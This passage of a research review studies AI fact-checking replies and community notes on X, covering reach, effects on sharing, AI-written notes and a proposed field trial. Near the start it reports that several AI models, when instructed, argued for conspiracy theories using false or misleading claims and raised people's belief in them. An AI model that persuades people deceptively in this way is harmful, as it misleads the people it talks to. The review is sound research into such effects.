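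Grok has no such instruction when it answers a question about antibiotics, so these results don't estimate the harm from ordinary mistakes. They do show that people can't rely on the quality of an AI's arguments to tell which side is right.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them were not detectably less persuasive. The share of its claims in favour of the theories that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In some conversations, the AI argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

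The effect also depended on the model. When instructed to raise belief in the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. But every participant got that correction immediately. If Grok posts a correction the next day, most of the onlookers who read its mistaken reply will never see it.

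The accuracy instruction removed only part of the effect because true statements can mislead. For example, an AI reply could say that doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics to people with flu but leave out that the drugs treat bacterial infections that can follow flu. Every sentence in the reply would be true, but readers might conclude that the man's post was right.

### Whether an AI should say it is unsure

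When an AI can't determine whether a post is true, it can guess, express uncertainty or say nothing. The evidence on expressing uncertainty is mixed.

The stronger evidence against hedging is that people believed and shared the two false headlines more after ChatGPT said it was unsure. Wu and colleagues' experiment also linked hedging to misunderstandings, but that is weaker evidence. The AI in their fact-checking task was always right, so hedging had no mistakes to soften and could only do harm.

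An AI reply can also express doubt too late to be useful. In the NPR test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France by attributing the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and few people skimming a thread would read that far.

A wrong verdict can do more damage than an "unsure" one. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, "unsure" verdicts from ChatGPT made no detectable difference to belief in 13 true headlines, while wrong "false" verdicts lowered belief in four others by 12.8 points. If ChatGPT had labeled those four "unsure" as well, most of the harm might have disappeared. Forcing it to choose between "true" and "false" did not make it more accurate overall.

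Wu and colleagues also cite experiments in which an AI's expressions of doubt made people rely less on its wrong answers and check more for themselves. Those participants had a task to complete, which gave them more reason to look things up than someone who sees a correction under a post.

In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated falsehoods more often as they stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025).

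That leaves about 51% of responses debunking the claim in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so the chatbots gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But when they answered, they were right about 74% of the time in 2024 (51% out of the 69% they answered) and 65% in 2025. Chatbots had gained web access by then, so the change in refusals may not explain all of these differences.

An AI may also decline to answer because a subject is politically sensitive, rather than because it is unsure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

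Doubt is most likely to help when the AI expresses it mainly about claims it would otherwise get wrong, and when the wording doesn't support the claim. DFRLab describes a viral post claiming that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said that it could not verify this. It could also have pointed out that the same user had made the same claim as an April Fool's joke. That would give onlookers a reason to be suspicious without a verdict the AI can't support, whereas saying "it is possible" makes the claim more believable. No experiment has compared these two ways of expressing doubt.

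An AI that writes community notes can also skip a post when it has nothing useful to add. Grok is less free to do that because someone has publicly asked it a question and is waiting for an answer.

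## Reach, speed and sharing on live platforms

Surveys measure what a correction does to people who see it. On a live platform, most people who see a false post never see the correction, so the effect on the post's whole audience is smaller:

average change in belief = share of viewers who see the correction × change in belief among those who see it

Platform data give some idea of the share who see the correction, which for AI replies is usually tiny.

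### How few people see an AI reply

Bobek and colleagues sampled exchanges with Grok that took place between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Users tagged Grok a median of 5.2 hours after the thread began, and the median answer got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

Say the antibiotics post gets 100,000 views and Grok's reply gets 44. If the reply lowers belief by 10 points out of 100 among the people who see it, average belief among everyone who sees the post falls by:

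10 × 44 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0044 points

Ten points is a generous assumption for a two-sentence reply, since long chatbot conversations had roughly that effect. But even if the reply took all 44 people from complete belief to complete disbelief, the average would fall by only 0.044 points, so the size of the effect hardly matters here.

The median of 44 views is a rough figure. A view means that the reply appeared on someone's screen, not that they read it, and one of the viewers is normally the requester. The median also covers all of Grok's answers, including its replies to jokes and requests for pictures. A reply under a post with 100,000 views probably gets more than 44, because more people read the threads under popular posts.

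These data also come from the launch period. In the sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once, and many may just have been trying it out. Wack and Warren have newer figures for January and February 2026, when Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, down from 2.7 minutes. Notes were still far slower, with the median displayed note appearing 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the posts that users asked about, 84.4% never got a note of any kind and 3.3% had one on display.

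Wack and Warren did not measure how many people saw Grok's answers, so the launch figure is still the best guide to reach. They mention that X now answers only paying subscribers when demand is high.

### Threads where the reply is easy to see

The median is a poor guide to the posts that matter most, which attract many requests. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced Indicator's public tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language fact-checking requests.

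The AI-generated video of a destroyed airport had 6.8 million views and drew 312 answers from Grok. If each answer got the median 44 views, together they got about 13,700, or 0.2% of the video's total. The true figure could be much higher, because a few answers near the top of a thread can get far more views.

The table shows how the effect on average belief grows with visibility. The last column assumes that a correction shifts readers' beliefs by 4 points out of 100, about as much as a stranger's comment did in the survey experiments.

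| Share of the post's viewers who see the reply | Fall in average belief if the reply works by 10 points | If it works by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.044% (44 in 100,000) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| 0.2% (the airport video, at 44 views per answer) | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.2 |

X could move replies towards the bottom row by pinning them under the post. Pinning would also make Grok's mistakes, such as its false confirmations of the airport video, as visible as its accurate replies.

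Seeing a dozen "@grok is this true" replies might make onlookers suspicious of a post even if they read none of the answers, though nobody seems to have tested this. Mantzarlis treats a cluster of these replies as a good sign that a post could contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim.

### How much displayed notes reduce sharing

Community notes reach far more people than AI replies, and there is good field evidence on how they affect sharing. When X introduced them, it ran a randomised test in which users who could see notes liked and reposted misleading posts 25% to 34% less than a control group. But a test on individuals can't measure the total effect on spread, because each person who decides not to repost also keeps the post from their followers, some of whom would have passed it on.

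Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, therefore compared whole posts. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. They chose weights so that the mix gained views, replies, likes and reposts at nearly the same pace as the real post until its note appeared. The mix's later growth is an estimate of how the real post would have spread without a note.

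For example, a post might have 1,000 reposts when its note appears and 1,300 two days later, while its synthetic control goes from 1,000 to 1,600. The note would have halved later reposts (300 instead of 600) but cut total reposts by only 19% (1,300 instead of 1,600). The table gives the actual averages after 48 hours.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
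| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

These figures also make it possible to estimate how many viewers a note reaches. The average noted post got 2.73 million views, about 160,000 fewer than expected. If that was 13.5% of the views still to come, the post had about 1.7 million views before the note appeared and 1.0 million after it. A note was therefore on display for about 37% of views. If it lowered belief by the same 10 points among the people who saw it, average belief would fall by 3.7 points, more than 800 times the effect of the reply with 44 views. (Very popular posts dominate these averages, and not everyone who sees a noted post reads the note.)

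*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with a different method, found a bigger effect. It matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed. Notes cut later reposts by an average of 62.0%. The two studies' estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. The effect grew from about 25% in October 2022 to about 70% in mid-2024, and monthly estimates were between 46% and 55% during the period that Slaughter and colleagues studied.

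In both studies, something other than the note could explain its apparent effect. For instance, a newspaper might debunk the claim just as raters agree on a note. To check their method, Slaughter and colleagues reran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in the hour before the note actually appeared. They also got similar results when they built the synthetic controls only from posts whose undisplayed notes had scored highly.

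Sharing did fall, but this may not reflect any change in belief. Reposts and likes fell much more than views did, so most of the people who would have seen these posts still saw them. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened long chains of reposts more than the drop in the number of reposts alone would predict. This would happen if notes influenced the poster's followers less than people further along the chain. Followers may share the poster's views or feel loyal to the poster.

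### What a slow note costs

Notes that appear early prevent far more sharing than those that appear late. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts that received notes into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

| Time from post to note | Change in later reposts | Change in total reposts | Reposts prevented per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% | 673 |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% | 285 |
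| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% | 95 |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% | 2 |

A note that appears within the first two days is still fairly good at discouraging people who see it from reposting, but the later it appears, the fewer reposts are left to prevent. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that posts with displayed notes got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. The groups in the table also contain different posts, so delay may not explain all of the differences between them.

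A very late note can increase a post's views and replies. In the group with the slowest notes, later views were 13.6% higher than expected and later replies were 27.0% higher, although likes and reposts still fell.

The delay is worst in a crisis. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, looked at popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% of the claims it sampled got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. If notes that late prevent about 4% of a post's reposts, and the sampled claims were about equally popular, the notes would have prevented about 0.4% of all reposts of those claims (10% × 4%).

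AI replies have this problem too, because by the time users typically tag Grok, a post has already had nearly half of its early reposts. None of these studies estimates how Grok's replies affect reposting, but the effect on the post as a whole can't be large if hardly anyone sees the replies.

AI-written notes are a more promising way to save time. Miller and colleagues report that posts in the widest feed X supplies to AI writers have a median age of about three hours, and that a tenth arrive within nine minutes of being posted. In June 2026, when X's own Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, though its notes still had to wait for human ratings.

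### Whether authors take the post down

A displayed note also makes the author more likely to delete the post. In Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues' data, authors had deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of posts whose notes stayed hidden. After matching similar posts, the researchers estimated that a displayed note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. But raters may be more likely to approve notes on posts that are plainly wrong, which authors might have deleted anyway.

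Gao, Zhang and Rui, in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, got around this by using the 0.40 threshold for display. A note with a score of 0.41 is public, while only contributors can see one with a score of 0.39. The posts under two such notes should be almost equally misleading, so a jump in deletions at the threshold is probably due to the public display. The study covered 264,600 posts from 2024 and 2025, and people were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. Strictly, this result applies only to notes with scores close to the threshold.

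Rui thinks people delete posts mainly to protect their reputations, and verified users deleted theirs especially quickly. If he is right, an AI reply with 44 views should put little pressure on the poster, because so few people see the contradiction. Deletion also comes too late for people who have already read the post, and it removes the correction along with the claim. *From Labels to Behaviors* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that posters post less after a note, whereas the matched comparison found no average change.

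### AI-written notes: higher ratings, fewer on display

If notes are much more visible than replies, it matters whether AI can write notes that people accept. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, it searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether the post needed a note, and wrote one if so. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

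Raters scored the AI notes higher. With "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the AI's advantage depended on the rater's position on X's political scale, where negative numbers are on the left:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × position − 0.190 × position²

In Li and Bakker's model, raters in the centre and left-leaning raters at −0.5 scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage fell to 0.01 for right-leaning raters at +0.5 and turned negative for those furthest to the right. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better rated across the political spectrum, which fits the average ratings in all three of their groups but not the model's estimates for raters furthest to the right.

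Yet X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Much of this gap may come from timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write at any time. On posts that had both kinds, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note. Later notes get fewer ratings, and AI notes received a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes.

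A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score even if raters like it equally well, because X's model pulls every estimate towards zero, and the pull has less effect as ratings accumulate. As a simplified illustration, suppose the pull is equivalent to five extra ratings of zero, and two notes have the same true helpfulness of 0.45. The note with 51 ratings scores 0.45 × 51 ÷ 56, or 0.41, and is shown. The one with 22 ratings scores 0.45 × 22 ÷ 27, or 0.37, and stays hidden.

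To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). They also passed the display threshold slightly more often, but that difference was not significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, a small advantage for the AI.

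In explaining their ratings, raters more often said that AI notes had good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less often called them argumentative or biased. They called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often, but more often said that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI sometimes took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them.

None of this shows that AI notes change more minds. Raters are volunteers, and someone who already knows that antibiotics don't cure flu can rate a note helpful without changing any belief. To measure belief, researchers would have to ask ordinary readers about the claim, with and without the note. There is also a small reason to doubt the effect on sharing. The AI notes were longer than human ones and harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade one, and Slaughter and colleagues found that notes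 in simpler language were associated with larger drops in reposting.

### Whether AI drives out human note-writers

AI replies could do harm indirectly if people who would have written a note see that Grok has answered and don't write one. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that tested this. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation in Community Notes if Grok had not launched. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

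An estimate of Grok's effect from a projection like this also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the spring of 2025. The baseline ran from about December to early March and included a presidential inauguration, so some decline might have followed anyway. In October 2025 Indicator also reported signs of fatigue among the programme's contributors, who write notes knowing that X never displays about 90% of them.

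In the data from Bobek and colleagues, heavy tagging of Grok on a post was associated with neither more nor fewer helpful notes, so there is no sign that Grok displaces notes on individual posts. But this comparison could easily miss displacement. Contentious posts attract both questions to Grok and notes, which would hide a tendency for one to replace the other. And if contributors left the notes programme because Grok seemed to make it unnecessary, notes would become rarer on all posts, including those where nobody had tagged Grok.

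Zhou and Hou's result is therefore compatible with Bobek and colleagues', and there was probably some displacement in 2025, though its size is unknown. It wasn't total, because contributors were still writing notes on posts that users had asked Grok about. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that had a note, the median first note came half an hour after the first question to Grok.

AI note writers may have displaced more human work than Grok's replies have. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme, call AI writing "additive" because displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after X admitted the first AI writer. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September, as it had in June, people were writing at most 89 displayed notes for every 100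 they had written a year earlier (48% of 186).

For 42% of noted posts, only AI writers had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues think human contributors saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write their own. If so, AI notes would be displacing human ones, but fairly harmlessly, because readers still got a note. On other posts, perhaps no person would ever have written one.

It would be worse if AI replies led to fewer displayed notes. On the figures above, one displayed note lowers average belief by as much as AI replies under about 840 posts of the same size. If 3.3% of those posts have a displayed note, as in Wack and Warren's sample, there would be about 28 notes among them. If the replies discouraged contributors enough that one fewer note was displayed, the whole gain from the replies would be cancelled.

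Requests to Grok may now have the opposite effect, because X passes posts to AI writers when users ask Grok about them. In June 2026 the widest feed held about 683,000 posts, and the Community Writer had notes displayed on 946 of the posts it took from that feed, or about one in 720. Miller and colleagues do not say how many posts entered the feed because someone asked Grok about them. If most did, the resulting notes would have lowered average belief slightly more than Grok's own answers.

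## What a good test would measure

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI replies to live threads and then followed the people who saw them. Estimates of the replies' impact therefore combine effects measured in surveys of one group of readers with view counts from another. A better test would measure both effects and views in the same threads. It would also have to avoid some common mistakes in choosing what to measure, what to compare replies with and which replies to include.

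### Better judgement, or just more doubt

Discernment, the gap between average belief in true and false posts, can widen even when readers are no better at telling the two apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering, explains how. Every post leaves a reader with an impression of how true it seems. True posts seem truer on average, but the impressions overlap, so the reader has to choose a cut-off and believe whatever lies above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that true and false posts leave. Response bias is the position of the cut-off. If readers answer yes or no for each post, researchers can calculate both:

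sensitivity = z(share of true posts believed) − z(share of false posts believed)

response bias = −½ × [z(share of true posts believed) + z(share of false posts believed)]

Here z turns a percentage into a distance on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 31% becomes −0.5. A higher response bias means a more reluctant reader. The figures below are invented.

| | No corrections | Corrections make readers warier | Corrections make readers better judges |
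|---|---|---|---|
| True posts believed | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| False posts believed | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| Discernment (points) | 34 | 38 | 53 |
| **Sensitivity** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.5** |
| Response bias | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the middle column, sensitivity has not changed. Readers have only moved their cut-off for believing a post, and they now reject 15 more of every 100 true posts. But belief in false posts falls by 19 points and discernment rises by four, so a study using either measure would report a success.

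Rating scales add another problem, because the gap between average ratings for true and false posts can change even when people's ability to tell them apart doesn't. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) modelled people who rate posts from 1 to 7 and whose ability stays the same. The gap was 0.997 when people used the whole scale, 1.184 when they were more cautious, and 2.180 when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

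Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve. It is roughly the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Because the measure uses only the order of the ratings, it varied by just 0.019 across the same three cases.

The choice of measure can reverse a published conclusion. An earlier study found that after playing *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach people to spot misinformation, players showed a wider gap between their average ratings of true and false posts. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that the area under the curve barely changed, from 0.82 before the game to 0.83 after, while response bias clearly rose. Many studies of corrections also rely on gaps between average ratings, so some of their smaller gains in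 discernment may come from how people used the scale.

Estimating the area under the curve requires more ratings from each person. Someone who rates three true and six false posts, as in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, provides only 18 true-false pairs. Spillovers also don't show up in a single figure for all posts, so researchers should report average belief separately for corrected false posts, uncorrected false posts, true posts, and true posts that the AI wrongly disputed.

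### Outcomes that a quick belief rating misses

| Outcome | In the antibiotics thread | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Inference question | "Why did he recover so quickly?" | People who reject the claim but still reason from it |
| Belief after a day and a month | "Do antibiotics cure flu?" | An effect that fades as people forget the reply |
| Actual reposts | Whether a reader passes the post on | A change in behaviour, with or without a change in belief |
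| The poster's later activity | What the man posts and reposts over the next month | A poster who reacts by posting more, or worse |

Inference questions need a comparison group that never saw the post, because some people would credit the pills even without seeing it. To measure delayed belief, a test should survey different people at each date, since a survey after one day reminds participants of the claim and could change their answers a month later.

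A test of how notes affect posters' activity needs a comparison group of people who have also just posted. As Chuai and colleagues point out, a note can appear only after someone has posted, so any window around a note begins with a burst of posting. Activity will tend to drop afterwards even if the note had no effect, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that drop would look like an effect of the note. Researchers should count reposts as well as original posts, because the Twitter experiment with polite bots found worse behaviour only in reposts.

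### What to compare the reply with

Suppose four groups rate the antibiotics claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Again the numbers are made up.

| What the group saw | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| The post | 45 |
| The post and "@grok is this true?", with no answer | 42 |
| The post, the question and Grok's reply | 35 |

The AI reply lowers belief in the claim by 10 points compared with the post alone, but people who read the whole thread still believe it 5 points more than people who saw nothing. The 10-point fall matters to a platform deciding whether to let an AI answer under a post that people will see anyway, and the 5-point rise matters if the platform could instead stop recommending the post.

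The rise also matters if a reply draws new readers to the thread. Each existing reader who sees the reply ends up 10 points lower, while each new reader ends up 5 points higher. The benefit disappears once the reply brings in two new readers for every existing one.

This difference makes some published results hard to compare. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* used uncorrected posts as its baseline. Tang and colleagues found no effect from a user's correction, but they compared it with a group that saw no thread, so the correction could still have undone most of the damage from the false claim.

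Comparing results with the group that saw only the question isolates the effect of Grok's answer. In the example, 3 of the 10 points come from seeing that somebody had doubts. A fifth group could see a human correction, since AI replies may be replacing human ones.

### Which replies to test

Researchers need a random sample of Grok's replies, including the wrong ones, to measure how the replies affect beliefs. An experiment that uses only hand-picked correct replies measures how AI replies could affect beliefs if the AI never made mistakes.

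Such a sample would include many poorly sourced answers. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without evidence. A survey using well-sourced refutations would therefore test a kind of answer that onlookers see only some of the time.

Testing only correct verdicts could greatly overstate the benefit. Suppose each "false" verdict lowers belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and 80 of every 100 are correct. A study that tested only the correct ones would find a helpful change of 0.12 points per reply. In a random sample, the 20 wrong verdicts would lower belief in true claims, which would cancel out the benefit of 20 correct ones and reduce the average helpful change to 0.072 points per reply.

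A random sample of replies may contain too few of the worst errors to study. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, the harmful results came from only six headlines. Researchers could grade 1,000 randomly chosen replies, test every one that wrongly rejects a true post and a random selection of the others, and weight the results to match how often each kind of reply actually occurs. Professional fact-checkers should grade the posts without seeing the AI's verdict. They will disagree about some posts, so researchers should run the analysis with and without those posts.

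Readers may also misunderstand what a reply concluded. In Wack and Warren's study, two people sorted 100 of Grok's answers by whether Grok had called the claim true, false or mixed, or had declined to judge it, and they agreed on only 84. A survey should ask participants what verdict they think the reply gave, because a correction that people misread needs a different fix from one that they understand but don't believe.

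### Text, label and model name

A reply from Grok differs from a user's reply in its wording, in coming from an AI, and in carrying a company's product name. Comparing the two as they appear on X can't separate the effects of these differences.

To separate the effects of wording, the AI label and the brand, researchers could take two corrections of the same post, one written by Grok and one by a person, and show each under four names: an ordinary user, "AI assistant", Grok and Perplexity. This would make eight versions. Comparing the two texts across all four names would measure the effect of the wording. Comparing "AI assistant" with the ordinary user would measure the effect of the AI label, and comparing Grok with "AI assistant" would measure the effect of the brand. Hegemann used part of this design for labels.

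A crossed design is efficient because every participant contributes to every comparison. It is much less efficient for testing whether a name affects two groups differently. *@Grok Is This True?* found such a difference between Republicans and Democrats when the corrections named Grok. With equal numbers of each, detecting a difference in the effect between parties takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

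Putting a person's name on Grok's words deceives participants, so this part of the test should be done in a survey that tells them the truth at the end. Researchers should also check whether participants noticed the name, since many of the parents in Tang and colleagues' experiment did not. But they should keep everyone in the main analysis, because people who remember the source may be more attentive in general, and dropping the others could leave groups that are no longer comparable.

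### How the survey itself changes the answers

Participants who have just read "This is false" and then rate the claim can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Some will give that answer to be helpful or to avoid looking foolish. Li and Bakker cite this demand effect as a reason to distrust paid workers' judgements of AI fact-checks.

Nobody knows how much of the measured effect of corrections comes from participants giving the answers they think researchers want. One way to find out is to tell a random group what the study expects. If their answers match everybody else's, eagerness to please probably explains little of the effect. Another way is to wait a day and then ask about the claim along with a dozen unrelated ones, so that the survey seems unrelated to the thread.

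Asking people about accuracy changes what they say they would share, so surveys should ask some people about accuracy and others about sharing. In a live test, researchers can record reposts without asking anything. If they survey only some participants, they can also check whether those participants repost differently from the rest.

Surveys also make people look at the reply by putting it in front of them. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants choose whether to view AI fact-checks, participants opened only a little over half of them, even though this was a paid study and opening one took a single click.

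Comparing people who read a reply with people who skipped it would not solve this, because they differ in other ways. A sounder method compares everyone assigned to have the reply available with everyone assigned not to, and then scales up the result:

effect on people who see the reply = difference between the groups ÷ difference in the share who see it

If 30% of the group with the reply saw it, nobody in the other group did, and belief is 3 points lower in the group with the reply, then the reply lowered belief by 10 points among people who saw it. This assumes a reply affects only people who see it.

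### How many people a test needs

Small effects need large samples. For two groups of equal size in which each person gives one rating, the number of people per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* estimated falls in belief of 0.01 to 0.16 on a four-point scale, so 0.08 is a reasonable effect to test for. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.9, the test would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9² ÷ 0.08², or about 1,985 people per group. Detecting a fall of 0.04 would take four times as many, about 7,940 per group.

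Extra ratings from the same person help less than the same number from new people, because someone who believes one dubious post tends to believe others. The table assumes a correlation of 0.4 between one person's ratings of different posts.

| Design | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Separate groups, one rating each | 3,970 |
| Separate groups, four ratings each | 2,180 |
| Separate groups, eight ratings each | 1,890 |
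| Each person sees half the posts corrected, four ratings | 600 |
| Each person sees half the posts corrected, eight ratings | 300 |

The last two designs need far fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But if correcting one post changes belief in the next, belief in the uncorrected posts is no longer a valid baseline, so a study should also include some people who see no corrections.

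The table's figures also apply only to the chosen posts. If the true effect varies between posts with a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of the average effect across posts in general would have a standard error of at least 0.05 in a study with four posts, however many people took part. Detecting an average effect of 0.08 would take at least 13 posts.

The required sample size grows most when few people see the reply. If 30% of a group sees it, an effect of 0.08 among those people averages 0.024 across the whole group, and the simple design needs about 22,000 people per group. If only 5% see it, the design needs about 794,000 per group.

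### A field trial of AI replies

Surveys give researchers control but not realism, and experiments run by platforms give both but require the platform's permission. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the options and finds that none does well on every criterion. The trial proposed here uses two methods that outside researchers could apply on X, one for readers and one for people who post.

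| | Readers | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers who install a browser extension | Accounts that post a checkable claim nobody has asked Grok about |
| Unit of randomisation | Each claim, separately for each volunteer | Each account, for four weeks |
| Conditions | Grok's reply hidden, in its usual place, or pinned under the post | No request, or a request to Grok from the study's account |
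| Main outcomes | Belief, inferences, reposts | Posts, reposts, deletions |

#### Readers

A browser extension can change what one person sees on X without changing it for anyone else. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026) built one that altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. In the proposed trial, each volunteer would see nine claims that Grok had replied to. The extension would hide the reply for three, leave it alone for three and pin it under the post for three. If a volunteer saw the same claim in several threads, the extension would treat Grok's reply the same way each time.

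Randomising whole threads, so that everyone reading a thread is in the same condition, is a weak design when many people read the same one. If X did this and surveyed 200 readers of each thread, a correlation of just 0.02 between answers within a thread would make those 200 answers only as informative as about 40 independent ones. Randomising readers within each thread avoids this loss. Volunteers could still influence each other through reposts, but they would rarely encounter each other among X's millions of users.

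One group of volunteers would answer questions a day after seeing each claim, and another group a month after. Both would rate the claim, answer an inference question and rate other true and false posts. The extension would record which replies had appeared on screen. A third group would get no survey until the end, so that researchers could check whether the questions change reposting.

Suppose 60% of volunteers see a pinned reply, and the reply lowers belief by 0.08 points after a day and 0.04 after a month. Comparing pinned with hidden replies would then take about 1,100 people for the one-day survey and 4,400 for the one-month survey. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Stray and colleagues had 17,095 people install their extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. More would leave over a month, and researchers would need to check that people did not leave faster in one group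 than another.

A trial of realistic size couldn't detect how replies in their usual place affect beliefs. If 5% of volunteers saw them, the one-day comparison alone would need about 159,000 people. The trial should measure the share of people who see those replies, then multiply it by the effect of a pinned reply to estimate the effect of ordinary ones. This estimate would probably be too high, since pinning also makes a reply look more official.

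The extension would work only on computers. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Phone users may read threads differently.

#### Posters

Posters can still see a reply that is hidden from volunteers, so testing the effect on posters requires a different method. The study's account would publicly ask Grok about posts by a random half of the eligible accounts. Randomising accounts makes more sense than randomising posts, because the same people are corrected repeatedly. In Chuai and colleagues' data, 35.9% of the corrected accounts received 76.2% of the corrections.

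Other users will ask Grok about some of the comparison group's posts. The accounts behind those posts must stay in the comparison group, even though keeping them makes the measured effect smaller, because dropping them would remove the posts that aroused the most doubt from that group only.

A good test would look for the 10% rise in posting that Chuai and colleagues found among the most misleading accounts. Judging by the precision of their estimate, a trial would need roughly 4,000 such accounts to detect a rise of that size. Researchers should also count the community notes proposed under each post, in case Grok's answer discourages people from proposing them.

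#### Harms, consent and disclosure

The trial should track belief in true posts that Grok wrongly rejects, in false posts it wrongly confirms, and in posts with no reply. It should also record abuse aimed at the study's account. An independent panel should review replies as they appear and be able to unpin dangerous ones. The trial should exclude claims about emergencies, such as evacuation orders.

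Volunteers would agree in advance to let the extension change some of the threads they see, without knowing which replies it moves or hides. Afterwards they would get an accurate verdict on every claim. Hiding a reply carries a small risk, because few people see replies in their usual place.

Including posters is harder to justify, because asking for their consent first would spoil the test. Any user could write the request to Grok, and the answer appears under Grok's name. Even so, the study's account should say that it belongs to a research project, and posters should learn about the trial when it ends and be able to withdraw their data. Tang and colleagues mention the ethical concerns that followed when researchers posted undisclosed AI comments on a Reddit forum. Disclosure might soften posters' reactions, which is an acceptable drawback.

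Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe a more protective design on Bluesky, a social network whose software outside developers can modify. Participants use the researchers' own version of the app, and when they repost misinformation, the repost appears to work but never leaves the app. This protects other users from the falsehood, but it requires deceiving participants and cannot show how far a post would have spread. Only X could measure how pinned replies affect a post's spread, by pinning them for everyone in randomly chosen threads.

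#### Results that would count against deployment

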